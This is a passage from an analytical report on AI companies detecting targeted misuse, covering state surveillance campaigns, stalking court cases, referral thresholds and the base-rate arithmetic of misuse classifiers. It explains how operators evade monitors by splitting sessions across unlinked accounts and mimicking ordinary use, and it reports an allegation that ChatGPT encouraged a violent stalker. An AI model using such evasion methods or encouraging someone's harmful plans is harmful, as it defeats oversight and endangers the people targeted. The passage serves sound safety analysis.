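| "Cyber special operations" | Apparently low: one account, used mostly for editing | More than 20 dissidents, by the user's account | Reporting to superiors |
| Li Ying and other commentators, June 2026 | Moderate: a group of accounts | At least four | Research, writing, software, reporting |
| Silver Lining Playbook | Low: a small set of accounts | Unknown | Research, writing in English |
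| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | High: messages from over 100 groups | Unknown | Research, translation, writing, reporting |
| Religious leaders (GTG-14020) | High: four lines of work, with daily reports | Unknown | Research, translation, reporting |
| "Stability maintenance" (GTG-14021) | From a single prompt to daily automated work | Ten citizens on one list, others unknown | Research, software, reporting |
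| Iranian units (GTG-34007) | High: 16 accounts and 155,216 tweets | 39 accounts picked out; 6,388 people profiled in a year, by the organisation's own count | Research, software |
| Imitated activist (GTG-84006) | High: 51,944 messages analysed | Dozens profiled; over 30 sent false news | Research, writing, live conversation |
| Emirati dossiers (GTG-84002) | High: hundreds of sessions | At least 18 | Research, writing, reporting |
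| Malian platform (GTG-50027) | Probably high: a large software project by one subscriber | Unknown, out of 25 million SIM cards | Software |
| Temp.HEX | Unknown | Unknown | Research |

Campaigns with few victims often used AI heavily, because the operators processed a lot of material to choose the victims or learn about them. The Iranian unit went through about 4,000 tweets for every account it picked out. The operator pursuing the exile newspaper can skip this work. That operator most resembles the Chinese user who edited status reports, or the one at the police academy who got enforcement categories for named people from a single prompt.

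### Whether AI speeds up the work or replaces staff

AI may only help existing staff do familiar work faster, or it may let one person run a campaign that used to need a team. OpenAI's status-report case fits the first possibility better. Operators spread the hoax about Jie Lijian in 2023, and the operation against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT. The user said the work still occupied hundreds of people, even though they had several AI models. The Silver Lining emails also followed a method that intelligence services already used to approach potential informants.

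Google similarly reported in February that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI, and in May it repeated this for influence operations.

Anthropic argues that AI now takes the place of analysts and engineers. The Syrian case supports this well, because an operator who didn't know Arabic kept up conversations in a Syrian dialect for several days. Without AI, the operator would have needed a translator and probably someone who knew the region. A contractor for Chinese state security could perhaps have hired both, so AI may have saved money without making anything newly possible.

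The case of the religious leaders could be even better evidence, because it would directly compare the same work before and after AI. In its overview, Anthropic says that a unit with many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In its fuller account, however, Anthropic describes one operator with four lines of work and doesn't explain how it learned the unit's former size. One person clearly produced a great deal, but it is uncertain how many people that person replaced.

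The Malian platform and the Qom unit's tools support the idea that AI can replace human workers, particularly in building software. Anthropic calls Claude the platform's "primary engineering workforce", and a national surveillance system is a large project for one consultant. But Anthropic doesn't report how skilled the consultant was or how long the work took.

The MEK network fits neither view neatly. A person could have read the activist's posts and imitated him, but probably not while also analysing 51,944 messages and keeping up many conversations. However, a committee approved the network's content, and at least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media. AI let an organisation that already had staff imitate a trusted person at length.

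In several cases, the operators also depended on powers that AI couldn't supply. Only Chinese security services could pressure relatives in Xinjiang, and only police could detain the ten citizens on the list. The Malian consultant needed a government's access to the mobile networks.

The balance may also be shifting. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) described AI as present in every phase of an attack. By September, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a move towards autonomous attacks. These assessments concern hacking in general, so they're only indirect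 evidence about campaigns against a few people. But the operators in Anthropic's surveillance and influence cases used versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and none used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

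## Court and police records of AI used against private individuals

The campaigns that AI companies describe are mostly run by governments, contractors and political groups. When someone uses AI against a former partner, a relative or a stranger, the evidence usually surfaces in a criminal case or a lawsuit. These records vary in how much they prove. A defendant who pleads guilty usually admits to certain facts, but an indictment contains only what prosecutors allege, and a civil complaint gives only one side's account. AI is often a side issue in these cases because stalking, for example, is a crime whether or not the defendant used AI.

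### Chatbots posing as a real woman

From 2008 until his arrest in 2024, James Florence, an IT worker in Massachusetts, harassed women he knew. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted using one woman's name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* identifies her as a university professor and names two of the services he used, CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, where people can design characters for sexual conversations. Prosecutors describe only what Florence did with the chatbots, so it is unclear whether either service noticed them.

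In 2017, Florence had posted an advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from the same woman. Someone has to answer the replies to an advertisement, whereas a chatbot could talk to any number of strangers in her name without Florence's attention. He didn't need AI for most of the campaign. He had been putting women's faces on nude bodies since about 2010, long before AI image generators, and he posted the professor's details on at least 15 websites. Strangers sent her dozens of messages, and some threatened to show the pictures to her colleagues or students unless she met their demands.

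Twitter refused to take down an account impersonating another of his victims, and the account was still public in February 2025. According to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025), he used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms and hid behind foreign email providers and services that disguise a user's location. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2025.

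The Take It Down Act makes it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In September 2026, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under it. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he got 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The sentence covers all of these crimes, so it doesn't show how much the AI-generated images added to it.

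### Encouragement from ChatGPT

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, pursued 11 women from five states between May and November 2025, most of whom he met at gyms. He followed some from work, turned up at their homes, posted their names and locations online and talked about breaking their jaws. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026) reports that he moved to another city whenever gyms banned him and people reported him to the police. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison in October, according to *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (WPXI, 2026).

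Prosecutors alleged that Dadig treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports the indictment's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. His guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened the women, but not how much the chatbot's advice contributed, because none of the charges depended on that advice. FindLaw's *DOJ Indicts Violent Stalker Allegedly Encouraged by ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI is not accused of wrongdoing.

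Advice to go to the gym and ignore critics was dangerous in Dadig's case, though it would be harmless for most people, because he was already frightening women at gyms, and two of them had obtained protection orders that he then violated. ChatGPT could have taken this into account only if he had mentioned it. The public record does not make clear what he disclosed or whether anyone at OpenAI looked at his account.

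### A stalking victim's suit against OpenAI

In 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. According to Harrison Dupré's *Stalker's Best Friend*, she alleges that her former boyfriend became infatuated with ChatGPT after using it to talk through their breakup in 2024. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* adds that he allegedly used it to write fake psychological reports, which he sent to people in her social circle.

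Her most serious allegation is that OpenAI restored the man's account in August 2025, a day after its automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. According to the complaint, a human reviewer decided the shutdown had been a mistake. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking, including Doe. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company warned none of them.

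Doe also says she asked OpenAI for help, and The Decoder reports at least three alleged warnings about the user. OpenAI eventually suspended his accounts but had not met her other requests when Harrison Dupré wrote about the suit. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that the man was later arrested for bomb threats and released because of a procedural error.

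All of this is Doe's side of the case. If it is accurate, the reviewer may have answered the wrong question. Someone checking whether a user was building a weapon that could kill many people could correctly decide that he wasn't, and miss that he was stalking his former girlfriend.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. This is the best-documented case of an AI company deciding whether to report a user to the police, although a school shooting is not a campaign against a few chosen people.

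In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled a Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to report it. They banned it but did not go to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

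*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees examined the shooter's ChatGPT account. According to that report, some of them wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

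After the police published the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had also used a second account, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. In April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later.

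### A threat that OpenAI reported

In another case, OpenAI did report a user to the authorities. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a breakup with his girlfriend of six months. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on USA Today. Zhou described her interests, the places she went and his jealousy of other men, and soon threatened rape, murder and suicide. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* quotes him: "I will kill her by the end of this month."

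CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026) confirms from court documents that OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his ChatGPT messages to the local sheriff's office. By then he was threatening her family too. The logs did not include ChatGPT's replies, but a deputy saw "a pattern of rehearsal and planning" in Zhou's messages, according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted by The Daily Wire.

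Officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had ended her relationship with Zhou by phone because she was afraid of his reaction, and had since blocked him on several platforms. He kept contacting her from app-generated numbers and once, while she was at her gym, sent her a message containing only its name. She had saved screenshots of many of his messages, so there was evidence of his actions as well as of the intentions he had stated to ChatGPT.

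Deputies arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. Under his plea deal, he received eight years' probation and avoided both prison and a felony conviction.

The outcome was much better than in Tumbler Ridge, but the timing is worrying. If Zhou wrote in March that he would kill her that month, his deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the logs. The published accounts don't give the date of the company's report, so either OpenAI or the FBI could have caused the delay.

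### Judging intent in an ordinary account

Dadig, Zhou and Doe's former boyfriend all seem to have talked to ChatGPT about their own lives. Unlike a state's operators, they had little reason to invent an identity or divide the work among several accounts. To stop people like them, a company therefore depends less on linking accounts and more on judging whether a user means what he writes. The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case is a partial exception, because better linking might have given OpenAI another chance to reconsider. Florence, who had 62 accounts, is a clearer exception.

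Automated detection also did better in these cases than one might expect. It flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and, according to the complaint, that of Doe's former boyfriend. In both cases, critics now blame the decision people made after the flag. But the sample is skewed, because the public usually learns about an internal flag when a company discloses it or a lawsuit uncovers it, and accounts that were never flagged have no flag to reveal. No flag has come to light in the cases of Florence and Dadig, for example. The systems may have missed them, or nobody may have published what the companies saw.

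### Ban, warn or refer

A company that finds a user apparently threatening a particular person can ban the account, warn the user, go to the police, or combine these.

Banning a user is quick and stops the company's own model from helping him. It does nothing to stop a man who already knows where his former girlfriend lives from harming her, and the company can no longer see what he writes. He may also switch to another service or open a new account.

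Warning the user lets the conversation continue and does relatively little harm if the company has misread them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises several measures of this kind that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI also plans to let it end conversations in which a person seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. This might calm someone who is only angry, but someone planning violence may learn not to mention it.

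Only the police can visit the target, compare the chats with evidence from elsewhere and make an arrest, but involving them also does the most harm if the company is wrong. Contacting the target directly might be quicker, but a company may know only a first name and the name of a gym. Doe was easier to identify, since she says she had contacted OpenAI herself.

### How the threshold for referral changed

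Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes OpenAI's published policy. An automated system flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and human reviewers can then inform the police if they consider the threat imminent. Edelson quotes the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

OpenAI has relaxed this test, according to O'Leary's letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and reviewers can find a risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

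The company had begun revising the criteria with experts "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so the work began before the shooting. The letter doesn't give the date on which the new criteria took effect. If it was before 10 February, reviewing old bans under the new criteria could have alerted police to the account in time. A company that lowers its threshold may therefore need to apply the new one to old cases.

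OpenAI still stated on its website in August 2026 that a threat must be imminent before it reports a user to the police, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean report on Zhou's arrest. The change concerns what reviewers may accept as evidence of an imminent threat. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic also reports some users to the police but has published no threshold for doing so.

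Even the relaxed standard doesn't cover most of what a patient stalker does. Florence exposed women to strangers for years, but the facts he admitted give no sign that he was about to attack them himself. Fake psychological reports can destroy someone's reputation without suggesting imminent violence. The operator targeting the exile newspaper would fall well outside the standard, because the newspaper's staff face exposure and intimidation, and the requests never mention hurting anyone.

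### The case for a duty to warn

These thresholds are voluntary. Arguments that the law should require more usually start from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a ruling about psychotherapists. In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Poddar killed her two months later.

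Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in their favour. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else, but the court found an exception in the special relationship between therapist and patient.

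There is a reasonable case for extending this idea to AI companies. Someone like Doe can change her locks or stay with friends only if she knows about the danger, and the company may be the only one that knows. The company has already had the conversation reviewed, so warning her would add little work. Telling the police may not be enough, since the psychologist in *Tarasoff* did that and the victim still knew nothing.

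The main obstacle to imposing such a duty on OpenAI is that it depends on a special relationship. A therapist has professional training and knows each patient, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never examined. Even if Dadig called ChatGPT his therapist, that doesn't make OpenAI one. However, the company now asks mental health experts to assess difficult cases, which makes its reviewers' work somewhat more like clinical judgment. A duty that applied only to threats a company had noticed could also reward companies for not looking. The court's phrase "should have determined" avoids this problem for therapists, who can be judged by their profession's standards, but there is no equally established standard for reading chat logs.

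California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Zhou's messages would probably meet that test. The Tumbler Ridge account might not, since O'Leary's letter mentions no identifiable target. A similar rule for AI companies would be easier to apply than a general duty to prevent violence, but it wouldn't cover users who never make clear whom they mean to hurt.

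Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) describes a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is liable for advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that its chatbot was responsible. The investigation concerns what ChatGPT told the suspect, so its outcome may not settle whether a company must warn people about a user it has noticed but not helped.

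### Objections to reporting more users

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that users who write about violence may be asking about the news, expressing fear or anger, or writing fiction. If a company reports users too readily, police could send armed officers to the home of a novelist, or of a stalking victim who was describing what she feared. A company also can't be certain that the account holder typed the threat, since Florence broke into several women's accounts on other services.

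Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters while talking to Claude. Anthropic informed the FBI, and South Korean police visited the man. They found no dangerous materials, though this doesn't prove he was harmless.

Fear of the police could also stop people from confiding in a chatbot. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) adds that she later mentioned getting a new gun, which makes Anthropic's decision to report her easier to defend. But anyone who uses Claude as a diary may now be more guarded. Justice William Clark likewise argued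 in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment and that violence might increase as a result. OpenAI learned of Zhou's threats only because he confided in ChatGPT, and people who read about his arrest may be less willing to do the same.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can reliably predict violence from what a person writes. The judges in *Tarasoff* accepted that therapists often can't predict it either, and required only reasonable care. The evidence in Zhou's case was mixed. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but 박 reports that his lawyer later said he owned none. He did admit in court that he had been stalking his former girlfriend.

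Court records can't show how often such threats are serious. They include people who hurt someone and people the police stopped, like Zhou, but not the unknown number who wrote something similar and did nothing. They also leave out victims who never learned that AI was involved or never went to the police. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how many dangerous users a lower threshold would catch, or how many harmless ones it would expose to the police.

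OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, the one relevant figure it has published. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that there was no baseline to judge the figure by. It is much larger than the 28 emergency requests for user data that OpenAI received from governments in the first half of the year, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page, but far smaller than the 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation that it filed in the same six months. The exploitation reports often concern images that are illegal in themselves, so reviewers may not have to predict what the user will do.

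OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A higher number of police referrals in that report could mean that OpenAI had found more dangerous people or had lowered its threshold for referral again. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many referrals involved a threat to a particular person and what the police found when they investigated.

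## The arithmetic of finding rare misuse

A company that lowers its threshold for acting on suspicious accounts finds more dangerous users but also disturbs more harmless ones. How many of each depends largely on how rare dangerous users are, which people tend to overlook. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the test wrongly flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it finds, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

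Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection, the search of a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins, and software that catches all 20. If the software also raises a false alarm for one in 100,000 innocent entries, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it does so for one in 1,000, only about 2% are. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concluded that the fallacy "remains in effect". Herley showed that criminals looking for profitable victims face the same difficulty.

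### How many flags are real

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a safeguard:

precision = (π × D) / (π × D + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the base rate, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all accounts that engage in misuse and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent but get flagged.

A hypothetical AI service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 run targeted campaigns like the one against the exile newspaper. The base rate is one in 100,000. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 of those 1,000 accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, or about 100,000. Its precision is therefore 900 / 100,900, or about 0.9%.

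A better detection rate would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 1,000 campaigns would have a precision of 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%. This is why Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

The result also depends on whether the company checks accounts or conversations. If each account contains 100 conversations and the company applies the same 0.1% false positive rate to each conversation, it gets about 10 million false flags. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis" problem and left it for future research.

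The same classifier would have a precision of 99.9% in a test where half of the accounts ran campaigns. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of software that detects when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tested AI models as judges of hidden manipulation, calls high precision "an artefact of high prevalence".

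### What a review budget does

Suppose the company's reviewers can examine only 5,000 accounts. If they picked these at random from the flagged accounts, they would find about 45 campaigns. They would do better to raise the threshold so that the classifier flags only the accounts with the highest scores. If the detection rate then fell to 30%, they would find 300 campaigns and miss 700.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
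|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.0047% |
| Campaigns found | 900 | 300 |
| Campaigns missed | 100 | 700 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 100,000 | 4,700 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6% |

The stricter threshold has better precision but misses seven times as many campaigns. A company that judges its safeguards by the share of flags that turn out to be real could think the safeguards are improving while they miss more and more campaigns.

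Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, look for the monitor that detects the most misuse within a fixed budget. They allow a false positive rate of up to 10%. That may be reasonable for comparing monitors on a few thousand test cases, but in the invented example a 10% rate would flag 10 million innocent accounts.

Classifiers with the same accuracy score can also create very different amounts of work. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) used simulated data to test how well language models find employees who pose a threat to their own company. Two models had the same F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, but one flagged three people for further investigation and the other flagged 41.

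Reviewing 100,000 accounts may be feasible despite a precision of 0.9%. If each review takes ten minutes, the looser threshold requires about 19 hours of work for each campaign found, and about 17 people could finish all the reviews in six months. A large company could assign that many reviewers to protect people like the newspaper's staff. But its reviewers also have to handle other kinds of misuse, and each time an account is falsely flagged, a stranger reads an innocent person's conversations.

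Axelsson also doubted that people could do such work well. Based on studies of power stations and factories, he thought most operators would stop trusting an alarm system long before half of its alarms were false.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a campaign than to flag an innocent account. To find it, the company needs to measure how strongly the evidence points to misuse. The likelihood ratio, L, measures this by dividing how common the evidence is among campaigns by how common it is among innocent accounts. If 30% of campaigns and 10% of innocent accounts show a pattern, the pattern's likelihood ratio is 3.

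Let p be the probability that an account runs a campaign, given the evidence. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

The company should flag the account if the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of flagging it:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Combining the two gives the threshold:

L > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

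*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) recommends this kind of rule for diagnoses in medicine and many other fields. In a medical example from the US National Academies, 10% of the people screened have a disease, and the harm of a false alarm is a tenth of the benefit of finding a case. The threshold is then 0.9, so doctors should act even when the evidence slightly favours the patient being healthy.

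At a base rate of one in 100,000, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 100,000 to justify flagging an account if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 10,000 times worse, the ratio has to exceed only about 10. An account at that threshold has a one in 10,000 chance of running a campaign, so the company would be flagging accounts that were almost certainly innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains why this can be sensible. A bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

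How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the company does with the flag. Banning an innocent user is worse than reviewing their account, so a ban needs stronger evidence. But even at ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take one person about ten months of full-time work. That much work seems reasonable to stop a government from identifying a newspaper's sources, but not to stop someone from sending a few rude emails.

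A threshold of 10 may also be impractical. Evidence that strong is at least ten times as common among campaigns as among innocent accounts, so at most 10% of innocent accounts, or 10 million, can reach the threshold. The actual number could be close to that or far lower, depending on how well the classifier separates the two groups.

A company with a fixed review budget is also weighing missed campaigns against needless reviews, perhaps without realising it. In the invented example, returning from the stricter threshold to the looser one would find 600 more campaigns and add about 95,000 false flags, or roughly 160 for each extra campaign. A company that refuses to do this is acting as if a missed campaign were less than 160 times as bad as a needless review, though it may simply have kept last year's staffing.

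### Rare misuse and misuse that looks ordinary

Rarity alone doesn't make an attack impossible to find. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 370 million emails from nearly four years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and identified 19 spear phishing campaigns that tried to steal employees' passwords. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms. The paper's detector found 17 of the 19 campaigns with a budget of ten alerts a day, at a false positive rate of about 0.004%. In the invented example, a classifier with the same rates would find about 895 campaigns and flag about 4,000 innocent accounts, within the budget of 5,000.

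The detector considered only emails with a link that somebody had clicked, which reduced the number of emails from 370 million to about two million. It then ranked these by how unfamiliar the sender was and how rarely employees had visited the linked site. An email ranked highly only if it was suspicious on every measure. Three standard statistical methods, given the same information and the same budget, found only three or four of the campaigns, partly because they also flagged emails that were unusual in just one way. The attacks were equally rare for all four methods, so the difference came from how well each method used the evidence.

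The result of 17 out of 19 may overstate how many attacks the detector catches. The researchers identified some of the campaigns by checking alerts from earlier versions of their own detector, so they may not have counted attacks that no version could find. But the detector also found six of the seven successful attacks that the laboratory had already recorded. It missed the seventh, in which the attacker had put the fake login page on Dropbox, a popular file-sharing service, so the link looked ordinary.

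The laboratory's analysts also coped better with false alarms than Axelsson would have predicted. One analyst could review a month of alerts in 15 minutes, because a glance at the subject line, sender and link was enough to dismiss 98% of them. Reviewers at an AI company might need much longer to tell whether someone asking about a reporter's articles was a student or a spy.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much such resemblance affects a detector of attacks in an AI agent's sessions. The detector wrongly flagged about 12% of straightforward innocent sessions and 39% of hard ones. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when every innocent session was straightforward, 3.9% when every one was hard, and 7.6% with a mixture. With the mixture and only one attack in 1,000 sessions, precision would fall to 0.4%. Rarity and resemblance to innocent use both lower precision,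 but a better detector can make up for rarity if attacks leave distinctive traces.

If misuse looks exactly like ordinary work, an account's activity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help identify misuse, however common misuse is. Even if one account in ten ran a campaign, the company would know only that each account had a 10% chance of running one. The activity of the operator targeting the newspaper looks almost like ordinary work.

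### How evidence builds up

That operator is also persistent, which helps the company. Suppose each session has a likelihood ratio of only 3. One session raises the probability of a campaign from 0.001% to 0.003%, which is hardly worth attention. But if the sessions are independent, the company can multiply their ratios. Twelve sessions give a combined ratio of 3¹² = 531,441, which raises the probability to about 84%.

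The company can do this only if it knows the sessions belong together. If the operator divides them equally among four accounts that the company can't link, each account has a ratio of 3³ = 27 and a probability of about 0.03%. A company with a threshold of 10 would still flag all four accounts, but one whose review budget required a threshold in the hundreds would flag none.

*Magnet* (2026) likewise argues that checking sessions separately fails when a user pursues a harmful goal across many of them, and that companies should track what a user has accumulated over time. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that combining weak signals from many accounts catches misuse that checks on single conversations miss, though the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows.

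Collecting evidence takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes detection useless. But while an AI company waits for more evidence, the operator keeps approaching the newspaper's staff.

The wait could be long, because many sessions in a real campaign would contain nothing suspicious. Suppose that 30% of a campaign's sessions involve research on a private individual, compared with 10% of innocent sessions. A session with such research has a ratio of 3. A session without it has a ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78, so it is slight evidence against a campaign. After ten sessions, three of them with such research, the combined ratio is only about 4.6. After 80 sessions, 24 of them with such research, it is about 218,000, and the probability of a campaign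 is 69%. Reaching 80 sessions takes 16 weeks at one session every weekday.

These calculations all assume that sessions are independent once we know whether an account is innocent or runs a campaign, so one session doesn't help us predict the next. But a student writing a thesis about exile newspapers who researches a reporter on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. The second session adds little evidence, so multiplying by 3 again counts much of the same information twice. Swets and colleagues warn that such double counting distorts the final probability.

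The error can be large. If one innocent account in 1,000 belongs to someone like this student, whose sessions all look like those of a campaign, the service has about 100,000 such accounts, compared with 1,000 real campaigns. No matter how many sessions the company examines, the probability that an account with such sessions is running a campaign can't rise above about 1%, whereas the simple multiplication gave 84% after twelve sessions.

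Elkan notes that classifiers that assume independence tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but usually still rank cases correctly. A company could therefore use the scores to decide which accounts to review first, without relying on the 84% figure. But ranking can't separate the campaigns from the 100,000 accounts that look the same.

The company needs a different kind of evidence for that. Suppose the newspaper sends the company the email from the invented doctoral student, and the company finds the same text in one of these accounts. If such a match is 1,000 times as common among campaigns as among the lookalikes, the probability rises from 1% to about 91%.

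### Why rate limits make little difference

A rate limit doesn't require the company to judge what a request means, but it affects only people who use the service heavily. If the newspaper's operator sends each of the twelve staff three messages a week for 26 weeks, the total is

3 × 12 × 26 = 936 messages

The campaign sends about five messages a day. Even if the operator asks the AI for a draft and two revisions of each one, that takes only about 15 requests a day. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop a student from revising an essay. The company couldn't use the number of requests as evidence of misuse either, since plenty of innocent people make just as many.

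Rate limits can slow an operator who has to search large archives to choose targets, but this operator already has twelve names. Sending many more messages probably wouldn't help the campaign, because a reporter who got several interview requests a day from strangers would soon become suspicious.

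## Tests of classifiers and human reviewers

Whether an AI company finds the operator targeting the exile newspaper depends on its detection and false positive rates. The worked examples so far used invented rates, but researchers have measured real ones, mostly for single requests that are plainly harmful.

### Judging one request at a time

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested 11 systems on BELLS, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for monitors that screen requests to a chatbot. Five were specialised monitors from companies such as NVIDIA and Meta. The other six were general language models, which the researchers simply told to answer 1 if a request was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. The test included 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and 330 harmless ones.

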